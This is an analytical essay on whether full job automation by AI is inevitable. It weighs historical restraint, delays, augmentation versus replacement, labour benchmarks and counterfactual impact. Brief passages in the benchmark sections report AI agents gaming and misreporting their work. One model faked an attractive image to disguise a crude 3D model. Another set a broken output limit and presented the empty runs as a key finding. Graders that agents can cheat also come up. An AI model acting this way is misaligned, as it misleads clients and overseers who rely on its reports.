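Grace argues more broadly that the economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than people think. She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that safety or ethical concerns appear to have slowed. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that people neglect valuable technologies even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that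 a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

The history of penicillin is good evidence that a huge benefit doesn't guarantee immediate development. But governments and drug companies rushed to mass-produce the drug during the Second World War, so its history does little to show that societies can forgo a technology once they know what it can do.

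### Judging the advantage beforehand

Drago's claim that the founders can explain away any case of restraint holds only if no one can judge a technology's advantage before seeing what people did with it. People can often tell in advance whether a technology has a substitute and how soon it would bring benefits, but it is much harder to tell whether its advantage will be overwhelming.

Maas argues that when a country drops a promising project, later observers tend to assume that the project could never have worked and that the country would have raced ahead if it had been workable. Observers can also make the opposite mistake and see restraint where a technology failed for other reasons. Maas writes that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But the poor batteries of the time explain the outcome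 at least as well, and if they were the cause, this is hardly a case of restraint.

The size of a technology's advantage also depends on past decisions about it. In the 1960s, US nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition raised construction costs, and because companies built fewer plants, they also lost the chance to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts estimates that US safety rules increased the cost of a plant tenfold. The founders can now say that coal and gas generate electricity for nearly the same price, but the prices are close partly because of the restrictions they are trying to explain.

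Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and that governments subsidized renewable energy well before it could compete. Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and renewable energy now competes with fossil fuels on cost. Drago says it supplies close to half of the world's electricity. The actual share is about a third, but he is right about the trend. This history shows that governments can create the substitute that makes restraint possible, although it is not a case of forgoing a technology, because nobody had to give up electricity.

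Drago's other main example is the Apollo program, in which the US government developed the technology to reach the Moon long before any company would have. Apollo also gave makers of integrated circuits an early and stable market. The program is a good example of choosing what to develop first, but the United States undertook it because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, the kind of pressure the founders think people cannot resist. When the rivalry eased, the United States stopped going to the Moon, and nobody has walked there since 1972.

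The founders have said in advance that premise 2 covers AI. To make the premise testable, they would also have to say how long people must hold back a technology before they count as having forgone it. The founders allow for delay but don't say how much, so they could count even a fifty-year ban on AGI as a delay.

A technology may also offer a real advantage that governments don't believe in. Heninger argues that policymakers don't know that AI will deliver the growth its developers promise, because every new technology comes with such promises. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now that AI does far more useful work. But a government deciding whether to restrict AI still has to weigh a forecast of its benefits against a forecast of its dangers, and could reasonably find the forecast of dangers more persuasive.

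### Whether people could get better at coordinating

Past failures may also be a poor guide to the future if people become better at acting together. Kulveit objects that the founders' determinism leaves out this possibility. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilization able to form and carry out intentions could choose which technologies to develop. He would like people to build technology that helps them coordinate.

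One reply is that even if Kulveit is right about the trend, such a change might take 100 or 500 years, while AI is a problem for the next 10 to 50. That seems right about civilization as a whole, but countries don't need to coordinate on everything to restrain one technology. Right after the Second World War, the great powers seriously discussed avoiding a nuclear arms race, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed, but by 1968 countries had negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their ability to coordinate on nuclear weapons had grown considerably in 22 years, though not in time to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building thousands of them.

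### What a delay of decades would mean

Before he co-founded Mechanize, Barnett gave a 10–50% chance in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He cited the moratoriums on human cloning and heritable gene editing as examples of bans that might never end. He opposed such a pause for AI, partly because he thought that sustaining it for more than a few decades might require a global police state. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so he reasoned that even if a ban raised hardware costs by 1,000%, continued progress could cancel the increase in about a decade, and better algorithms would reduce training costs further.

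This is the best argument that restraint on AI would eventually fail, and it doesn't depend on historical analogy. Heninger answers that algorithms would improve much more slowly during a long pause because money and talent would move elsewhere. He adds that at several stages of making AI chips, only a few companies can do the most advanced work. He finds plenty of precedent for pauses of about 50 years but much less for pauses of 1,000. Governments would still have to prepare, and *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which they track new chips, keep large clusters in monitored data centers and restrict some research.

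A pause might also achieve little if developers caught up as soon as it ended, using better chips developed in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 and rose rapidly after drivers began using jet engines in 1963, though it never quite returned to its earlier trend. Many of the other graphs showed a pause followed by similar or slower growth, and many had no clear trend to return to. AI could be an exception, since companies would have strong reasons to use any spare computing power, but the search suggests catching up after a pause is uncommon.

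A delay of several decades would be long enough to change what people know and who makes the decisions. Grace criticizes the habit of treating a temporary delay as worthless. She points out that each extra year gives eight billion people more time to study the dangers, reach agreements or change their minds. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a formal model of an irreversible technology in which people learn both by developing it and by waiting. Waiting has drawbacks, but it preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. If premise 2 is true, stopping for good isn't an option, so this benefit is smaller, but people would still have extra time to prepare.

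The founders concede that delay is possible, which greatly weakens their argument from inevitability. Suppose that governments could postpone full automation from 2045 to 2075. A developer who helped to defeat that effort could not excuse doing so by saying that full automation was coming anyway, because the developer would have helped to bring it about thirty years sooner. The founders might reply that the delay would deprive many people now living of the chance at longer and richer lives, but that reason for speed doesn't depend on inevitability.

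## Whether AI that replaces workers must beat AI that assists them

Even if no country can do without AI, countries and companies might still prefer AI that helps workers to AI that replaces them. Premise 3 is that this preference could not last. Barnett and colleagues defend this premise by arguing that a robot, unlike a vacuum cleaner, can clean a room with nobody there.

A business that runs on cleaning robots can eventually grow much faster than one that relies on people, even if the robots clean no better, because a factory can turn out more robots in months, while raising and educating another worker takes about twenty years. But the example leaves out the possibility that one person could look after a hundred robots and step in whenever one gets stuck. The robots would then assist the worker who kept the job and replace the other ninety-nine, so a tool that assists workers can still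 eliminate most of their jobs.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI learns to do nine hours' worth of it instantly. A person still needs an hour for the rest, so the job now goes ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI can speed it up. In general, if a person does a share *h* of the job at the old speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster, then

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

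The speedup can't exceed 1/*h*, however fast the AI becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made a similar argument about computers with many processors.

| Share of the job left to a person | Speedup if AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
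| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI works ten times faster than people, automating the last 1% of the job raises the speedup only from 9.2 to 10, and an employer might not bother. If AI works a hundred times faster, automating that 1% doubles the speedup. This fits the founders' view that AI will assist people in the short run and replace them in the long run.

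Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, applies the same reasoning to science. AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators' approval. People might also not trust it with some tasks. He accepts that automating 99% of research could have far less effect than automating all of it, but replies that explosive growth might need full automation in only a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels, and mining and manufacturing robots. If he is right, his reply supports rapid growth but also weakens premise 3, because a country could automate those few industries and keep people in most jobs without falling far behind.

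A bottleneck also protects the people who work at it if demand grows enough. If cleaning a room still takes a tenth of the human labor it used to, all the cleaners can keep their jobs if customers want ten times as many clean rooms. If demand only doubles, four out of five cleaners lose their jobs. Demand for software or medical research might well grow tenfold as the price falls, but demand for tax returns probably won't.

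This protection is fragile. Once machines do everything else almost for free, the human part accounts for nearly the whole cost of the job, which makes it an attractive target for automation. Full replacement is also simpler for an employer in one respect, because an AI that can take over a whole position fits into the organization as it is, while a firm that automates half of each job has to reorganize the other half.

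### The case for steering AI toward assistance

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in "The Turing Trap" (2022) that AI researchers put too much effort into imitating people. Workers are easier to replace and lose bargaining power when AI imitates them, but they keep that power when it extends what they can do. The trap is that people who lose their economic power may also lose the political power to change their situation. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers, executives and policymakers all have stronger incentives to automate than is good for society. The US, for example, generally taxes wages more heavily than investment in machines.

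He also imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every job of the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and leisure, but no vaccines or jet travel. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things rather than automating old ones.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson have developed a similar idea in their recent work on pro-worker AI, meaning AI that makes people's skills more valuable, especially by creating new tasks that require human expertise. They want governments to tax labor and equipment more equally and to fund research on tools that complement workers.

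These arguments are strong as long as there are important tasks AI can't do. If taxes and research funding influence which kind of AI companies build, the founders are wrong to call the choice between agents and tools a false one, at least for now. But the economists' main assumption would no longer hold with AGI, because it could also do any new tasks people might create, as Barnett points out in an article Drago quotes. The Greek inventor's machines could make pots but not invent vaccines, whereas AGI could do both. Pro-worker policies might still determine how long people remain essential, and how much wealth and influence they have when that ends.

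Drago hopes AI that assists people can compete in the market. He expects tools for workers to become cheaper as companies make more of them, just as solar panels did. There are more individuals who could buy these tools than employers who want to automate, and consumers try new products faster, so developers would learn sooner what works. He also expects demand to grow as automation spreads, because people will pay for whatever keeps them employable. Drago concedes that this market would become much less attractive if many people lost their incomes first, so he wants developers to start now.

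The comparison with solar power has a serious weakness. Solar panels and coal plants are different machines, so improving one did little for the other. An assistant and an autonomous agent can run on the same AI model, and revenue from the assistant can help pay for the next model. Workers who buy AI to stay employable might therefore speed up their own replacement.

Drago also wants each person to have an agent that learns from their data and acts only for them. He argues that such an agent could use its user's unwritten knowledge to do some tasks better than an off-the-shelf model. But an agent that does the work by itself still replaces labor, even if the worker owns it. The owner would live on income from the agent rather than on wages, and only while it had knowledge that employers couldn't get elsewhere.

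Drago also proposes building superhuman tools for particular fields, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Barnett rejected a similar suggestion in an online discussion. He expects AlphaFold to do far less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs, because medical progress depends on much more than medical research. He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, since the scanners also needed industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He added that the usefulness and danger of general agents are "intrinsically linked", because people worry about them for the same reason they would be so useful, which is that they could greatly speed up technological progress.

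The MRI example is convincing about narrow medical tools. It is less convincing as evidence that AI must replace people, because general AI could help build all the other industries under human direction. The link between usefulness and danger also seems weaker than Barnett suggests. Both may increase with an agent's abilities, but the danger also depends on what the agent is allowed to do and how closely people watch it. If the two are inseparable, hastening the most useful agents also hastens the most dangerous ones, and Barnett has to rely on his separate argument that the danger is small.

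### How much of the work AI can do

The founders infer from the advantages of robots that virtually all jobs will be automated. For that to happen, machines must become able to do every job, and employers must then choose them. Even then, people might still have paid work, because customers could pay them for something other than the jobs people have today.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing whether AI can replace people in remote work. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's.

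In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (21.3%) or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

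Some of the earlier increase probably came from better test conditions. In the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950, while the average project was worth roughly $600. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would mean about $360 per success, less than the professional's price.

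These sums leave out the cost of checking which projects succeeded. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and someone had to open its 3D model to notice that the model was crude. Until AI can check such work reliably, a client needs a person to do it, and the speed of that person's checking limits how much work the client can use.

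AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, in which professionals compare AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The best model matched or beat the person on just under half the tasks in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On GDPval-AA v2, a variant that ranks models against each other rather than against people, Anthropic's Opus 5 had a rating of 1861 in mid-2026, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

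According to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*, the tests differ partly because GDPval describes its tasks in detail and requires little unwritten knowledge, whereas freelance clients often leave a lot unsaid. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, think the tasks in both tests are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

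Epoch AI, where the founders of Mechanize used to work, has tried AI on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for human work on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. In one experiment, Astra set such a low output limit for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. However, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a November test, including those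 two, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Even in programming, where Mechanize began, a lot is left to automate. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a test of whether its code changes were good enough to merge into real open-source projects (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

Nobody has measured most other occupations this carefully. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* covers 29 benchmarks, which together test at least one task in 208 of 923 US occupations, including 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells data and tests to AI developers, so it benefits if people think more tests are needed, but the gaps in healthcare and other hands-on work are plausible. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but notes that most jobs also involve a lot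 of other work.

Progress still looks faster than the founders expected in April 2025, when they predicted the complete remote worker for the 2040s. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has since doubled about every three months, and because it can't exceed 100%, it can double only once more. Even a perfect score wouldn't cover everything people can do remotely, so the forecasts could still turn out right, but they now look too late. Besiroglu had also worried about coherence over very long tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. The founders were more accurate about computer games. They told Patel that AI was very far from being able to play any new game it was given, and in mid-2026 it still couldn't playtest a real-time game.

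If the complete remote worker is only a few years away, tools that assist workers have little time to build the lead that Drago hopes for.

### What employers and clients have chosen

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. This adoption rate doesn't show whether people use AI to replace workers or to assist them.

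The Anthropic Economic Index provides some evidence by sorting uses of Claude into automation, where people hand over a task, and augmentation, where they work on it with the model. In September 2025 the two were about equal in Anthropic's chat app, at 49% and 47%. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, 77% of use was automation. By the January 2026 edition, augmentation was ahead again in the app, at 52% to 45%. These shares describe tasks rather than jobs. A programmer who hands Claude a task and starts on the next one counts as automating, but still has a job.

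Freelance markets show more directly whether clients replace people, since a client can stop hiring without firing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. The fall in demand is modest, but it happened while AI agents could do little of this work alone. Even at the end of that period, they could complete fewer than one in twenty projects on the Remote Labor Index. The growing importance of price also weakens the case for Drago's personal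 agents, which are supposed to earn money from what makes their owners distinctive.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, is more encouraging for freelancers. It describes a shift in what clients want, with larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding. It is still compatible with the UCLA result, because demand can fall for one kind of work and grow for another.

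The evidence on employees is mixed. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while pay had changed little. Most of the decline was in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them, which supports Brynjolfsson's view that the difference between the two matters. However, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Danish records up to 2024. Both studies used data from before AI agents became good at long tasks.

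Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. By comparison, US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, and some executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. So far, employers seem willing to replace people where AI is good enough, but it has not been good enough in most jobs.

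### Jobs where people want a person

Even if machines could do every job and employers used them wherever they were cheaper, some customers would still want a person. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and programs are now far stronger than any human player. But people still follow tournaments between grandmasters, and few watch programs play each other. The audience wants to see what a person can do, so a better machine is no substitute. The same is probably true of athletes, and of many singers and priests.

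The future of nurses, teachers and therapists is harder to predict. Many people say they want a human in these roles, but they also want to get well or pass an exam, and they might choose a machine that was cheaper, more patient and available at night. Many travelers were happy to stop using travel agents once they could book trips themselves.

The law also reserves some work for people. In many countries, only a licensed professional may prescribe certain drugs, and only a judge can send someone to prison. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The number of jobs these rules protect depends on how much work they require a person to do. If a doctor only has to sign, one doctor could approve a thousand prescriptions written by AI. If the doctor has to examine every patient, the rule protects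 many more jobs, but it also keeps treatment slow and expensive, which gives patients a reason to demand a change. Legal protection is likely to last longer where people care who decides, as they do with juries and parliaments, than where the rule exists only because machines used to be unreliable.

Jobs of this kind could become common even if they are rare today. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now, because machines made food cheap and people spent the savings on other things. If machines made most other goods cheap too, people might spend much of their income on things they specifically want from other people. Full automation as the founders imagine it wouldn't rule this out, since it concerns the work people are paid for now. But customers would have to be willing to pay extra for a human, and in most of today's jobs they have never had to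 choose between a person and a machine.

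## What one more accelerator changes

The first three premises are about what humanity as a whole will do. An engineer thinking of joining Mechanize has a narrower question about what would be different if she said no. According to premise 4, the only difference would be that full automation would arrive a little later.

### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened if they had not. If V stands for how good an outcome is, then

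impact = V(outcome if the firm acts) − V(outcome if it does not)

The second outcome is not simply the present world minus the firm. Without Mechanize, its engineers would have other jobs, and AI developers would buy training environments from other suppliers or build more of their own. Replaceability is the degree to which others would do the same work if a given person or firm did not. As a number, it is

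*r* = 1 − (drop in total output without the firm) / (the firm's own output)

Suppose Mechanize builds 100 environments in a year, and other companies would have built 90 extra ones without it. Mechanize's counterfactual impact on the supply is then only ten environments, and *r* is 0.9. *r* is 0 if others would replace none of a firm's output and 1 if they would replace all of it. It can exceed 1 if the firm's engineers would have built more in other jobs.

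Replaceability also depends on the period considered. If rivals need a year to catch up, a firm is hard to replace this year but easy to replace over a decade. "Someone else will do it" can therefore mean that others would do it just as soon, or only that they would do it eventually. Barnett and colleagues need the second meaning, since they invite engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", and a firm can't accelerate automation if others would do the same work just as soon without it.

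Premise 4 also says that only the date changes, but a company can be replaceable for some features of the outcome and not for others. One critic of the essay pointed out that a car going 60 miles an hour can stop by braking or by hitting a wall, and that the passengers care which. Someone will probably build environments for training agents whatever Mechanize does. But Mechanize's engineers spend most of their time making graders that are hard to cheat, and a rival with sloppier graders might train agents that cheat more. If so, a careful supplier changes how agents behave as well as when they arrive. This would count in Mechanize's favor, but the founders can't use it while claiming that only the date can change.

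### Why inevitability can't remove only the harm

Suppose the founders are right that only the date changes. Let *d* be the number of years by which a firm brings full automation forward, *b* the good done by having it a year earlier and *h* the harm done by having it a year earlier. Then

impact = *d* × (*b* − *h*)

If others would fully replace the firm's work, *d* is zero and the firm does neither harm nor good. Otherwise, *d* is positive and the firm brings both forward. Being more replaceable makes *d* smaller, but it shrinks the good and the harm in the same proportion, so it can't turn a harmful acceleration into a beneficial one.

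So a company that calls itself replaceable when people ask about lost jobs can't also claim to be irreplaceable when they ask about cures. The founders' argument still depends on *h* being much smaller than *b*.

### Harms that would come anyway

The founders could repair the argument by saying that some harms are the same whenever automation comes, while people lose benefits by waiting. Suppose full automation would end the careers of about a million accountants whether it came in 2040 or 2045, though not all the same people. If it came in 2045, people who died in the preceding five years would miss any cures it would have brought.

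In this version, inevitability gives the argument some support. The million lost careers occur in both outcomes, so they cancel out when one subtracts the second from the first. Even if the total harm of automation is enormous, *h* could be close to zero.

However, this only works if the harm is a one-off loss. If people are permanently less happy without jobs, bringing automation forward by five years adds five years of that unhappiness, just as it adds five years of the benefits. The size of the harm also can't depend on how well people have prepared, but for several of the worst harms it probably does.

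| Harm | Would a later date reduce it? |
|---|---|
| People lose control of AI systems | Yes, if safety researchers make progress in the meantime. No, if they can learn only from more advanced systems. |
| People without wages fall into poverty | Yes, if governments use the time to set up taxes and benefits that don't rely on wages. |
| Criminals or armies misuse AI | Yes, if defenders prepare faster than attackers do. |
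| A small group gains lasting power over everyone else | Yes, if legislatures limit that power first. No, if the group gains it during the delay. |
| Skills become worthless | Mostly no, though people with more warning could train for something else. |

Erdil's remark that researchers who paused AI would not learn much concerns the first row. He may be partly right, since it is hard to test a system that doesn't exist yet. But legislators don't need a working AGI to design a tax. Barnett expects most people to live on welfare programs, investments, charity, family support and a few jobs where customers prefer humans. People with few investments would depend heavily on welfare programs, so by his own account it matters whether governments have them ready.

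A long delay is also dangerous if somebody is likely to cause a catastrophe with biotechnology in the next few decades and AGI would help prevent it. This reason for speeding up AI is much weaker when AI is already progressing fast.

How much the date matters also depends on how close superintelligence is, so Zvi thinks speeding up ordinary automation could make sense if superintelligence is far off but is dangerous if it is near. If it is near, a company would have to choose very carefully which abilities to speed up. Zvi thinks this is difficult because data that teaches a model a particular job may also make the model more capable in general.

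By this standard, software was a bad place for Mechanize to start, because agents that program well can speed up the development of AI itself. Barnett disagrees, because he thinks a runaway feedback loop in software is unlikely and that automating software engineering therefore matters roughly in proportion to programmers' wages. But Besiroglu told Patel that he would consider such a loop quite likely if AGI arrived by 2027, because AGI would then have needed less computing power than he expected. So even on the founders' view, the danger is greater if AGI arrives sooner. Since AI has advanced faster than they predicted, the second half of Zvi's conditional deserves more weight now than it did when they started the company.

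### Ten developers and a hundred

One can extend the earlier example of independent teams, each with the same constant chance of success, to estimate how far one developer might move the date. If the expected wait with all *n* developers is *T* years, the wait without one of them is *T* × *n*/(*n* − 1), so

delay = *T* / (*n* − 1)

If ten developers face an expected wait of 10 years and one of them stops, the expected wait rises to 11.1 years. With a hundred developers and the same initial wait, one stopping adds about 37 days.

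| Number of developers | Delay if one stops, for an expected wait of 10 years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years |
| 5 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 1.1 years |
| 20 | 6 months |
| 100 | 37 days |
| 1,000 | 4 days |

The table assumes that when one developer stops, nobody takes over any of its work. If there were ten developers and the other nine took over nine-tenths of that work, the delay would be about 37 days instead of 1.1 years.

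Even a few days matter when they affect everybody. Four days for each of eight billion people add up to almost 90 million years of human life spent with full automation rather than without it. Whether that is a huge benefit or a huge harm depends on *b* and *h*.

Real developers aren't independent, so one of them can matter more or less than the model implies. They learn from each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so the rest may slow down when one stops. But that developer's engineers and investors may also move to the others, which reduces the loss. If all the developers are waiting for the same chips, they may succeed at almost the same time, in which case adding or removing one would make little difference.

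The constant chance is also unrealistic, because it means a developer is no closer to success after nine years than after one. In practice, one developer may be six months ahead. If it stops, the delay is at most about six months, provided the others don't depend on its work. If a developer far behind the leader stops, there may be no delay.

Mechanize is in a different position from a developer because it is a supplier. Suppose a supplier sells to every developer and makes each of them 5% faster. If it disappears and nobody replaces it, an expected wait of 10 years becomes 10.5. That six-month delay is the same whether there are ten developers or a hundred, whereas losing a single developer adds 1.1 years if there are ten and 37 days if there are a hundred. A supplier can therefore matter more than most of its customers. But the delay depends heavily on rival suppliers, and if they would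 make up nine-tenths of the loss, it is only about 17 days.

### How replaceable Mechanize is

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize predicts that a shortage of its product, realistic training environments, will soon leave reinforcement learning "severely bottlenecked", and it gives removing that bottleneck as its immediate goal. The prediction is plausible. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the analysts AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) attribute major recent gains in AI's abilities to developers using more computing power for reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning generally requires more tasks to practice on.

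Developers don't necessarily need Mechanize in particular. All the big AI companies build environments in-house, according to an investor quoted in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, though they also look for outside suppliers because the work is so complex. Dataconomy names several competitors. Surge, which had $1.2 billion in revenue from labeling data the year before, set up a separate organization to build environments, and Prime Intellect opened a hub where smaller developers can get them. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Deeptune had raised $43 million to build simulations of the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and software operations engineers. Mechanize's last funding round brought in $9.1 million. By July, Mercor had bought Deeptune, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley,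 2026).

Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* describes a market with a handful of large customers, of which Anthropic seemed to be the biggest. The investment firm estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. That is much less than the $1 billion or more that Anthropic's leaders had reportedly discussed spending. With so few buyers, Mechanize could affect a leading developer while still tiny, because it reportedly worked with Anthropic. But a large customer can also pay another supplier or do more of the work itself, which would make Mechanize less important.

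The best evidence that Mechanize is hard to replace is that Google was willing to discuss a price of more than $1.5 billion for a company of about 35 people, or over $40 million per employee. The Next Web cautions that the sum covers the whole arrangement and might include licensing fees, salaries and payments to investors. Still, Google could have hired other engineers or bought environments from other suppliers, and it apparently thought these people were worth far more than the usual salary.

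This fits Drago's claim that AI is severely short of talent. He points to Meta, which reportedly offered one researcher $1 billion, was turned down, and raised its offer to $1.5 billion. He concludes that talented people can steer the technology by choosing what to work on.

But high pay isn't a reliable measure of counterfactual impact on the date of full automation. Google's models had fallen behind in programming, and catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic could be worth billions to Google without giving the world anything those two companies don't already offer. A shortage of talent also means good engineers have other offers. Mechanize advertised salaries of up to $500,000, and many of the people who can earn that much would probably be working for another AI company if they hadn't joined. Their impact is only the difference between what they achieve at Mechanize and what they would have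 achieved elsewhere, so they add less than an engineer who would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so this calculation is rough. Suppose that environments account for a tenth of the pace of AI progress, that Mechanize supplies 5% of them by value, and that others would make up 80% of the loss if it disappeared. Mechanize then contributes 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1%, of the pace, which is about four days over ten years. If its environments are much better than its rivals', the true figure could be several weeks. It could be several years only if almost no one else could do this work competently.

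The people who moved to Google under the deal work mainly on mid-training, the stage between a model's general training and its final tuning, according to Sina. They used to make a product that any developer could buy, but now they work directly on Google's models. This may make them more useful to Google and less useful to everyone else. Google's licence is not exclusive, though, so Mechanize can keep selling to other companies.

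### Whether "someone else will do it" is an excuse

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his main examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Most people don't take this seriously as a defense, since a contract killer could use it too. But Glover thought that consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, would find it very hard to refute.

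He distinguished the claim that one person makes very little difference from the claim that one person makes none. The first often rests on what Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) calls a size illusion. A donor who saves one person from a famine hardly reduces the famine, but makes an enormous difference to that person.

In other cases, the effect on each person is tiny. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of a hundred beans. A week later, troubled by their consciences, they come back and each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). But the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible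 for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one person's lunch, and calls this the principle of divisibility. The principle applies to a firm that brings full automation forward by four days. No one may notice the difference, but the firm can't treat its effect as zero if many such firms together bring automation forward by years.

Sometimes harm comes in steps instead. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people's acts together have bad results, though no single act seems to matter. A butcher might order chickens in crates of 25, so only every 25th sale leads to a new order. Each customer then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens, which averages to one chicken per customer. AI progress may have similar steps, such as the point at which an agent becomes reliable enough for a company to use without supervision. One more environment would probably not make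 an agent that reliable, but it might. Critics of this reasoning reply that suppliers often keep spare stock, so one customer's chance of triggering an order can be far below 1 in 25. That reply would help Mechanize if developers had more environments than they could use, but Mechanize says there is a shortage.

When a person's work truly makes no difference to the main result, Glover looks at the side effects of doing or refusing it. The scientist who turns down the weapons job could do something useful instead, which the person who takes it might not have done. His refusal may influence colleagues, and he can oppose weapons research without seeming hypocritical. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he may get used to deceiving people. Glover admits that these effects aren't always decisive, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good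 by accepting.

People often answer the excuse by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this doesn't help. A full description of the scientist's situation includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the weapons job, and if every qualified scientist in that situation accepted, again little would change. If the description leaves out what others will do, following this test can lead to disastrous choices, such as one country disarming when its enemies won't.

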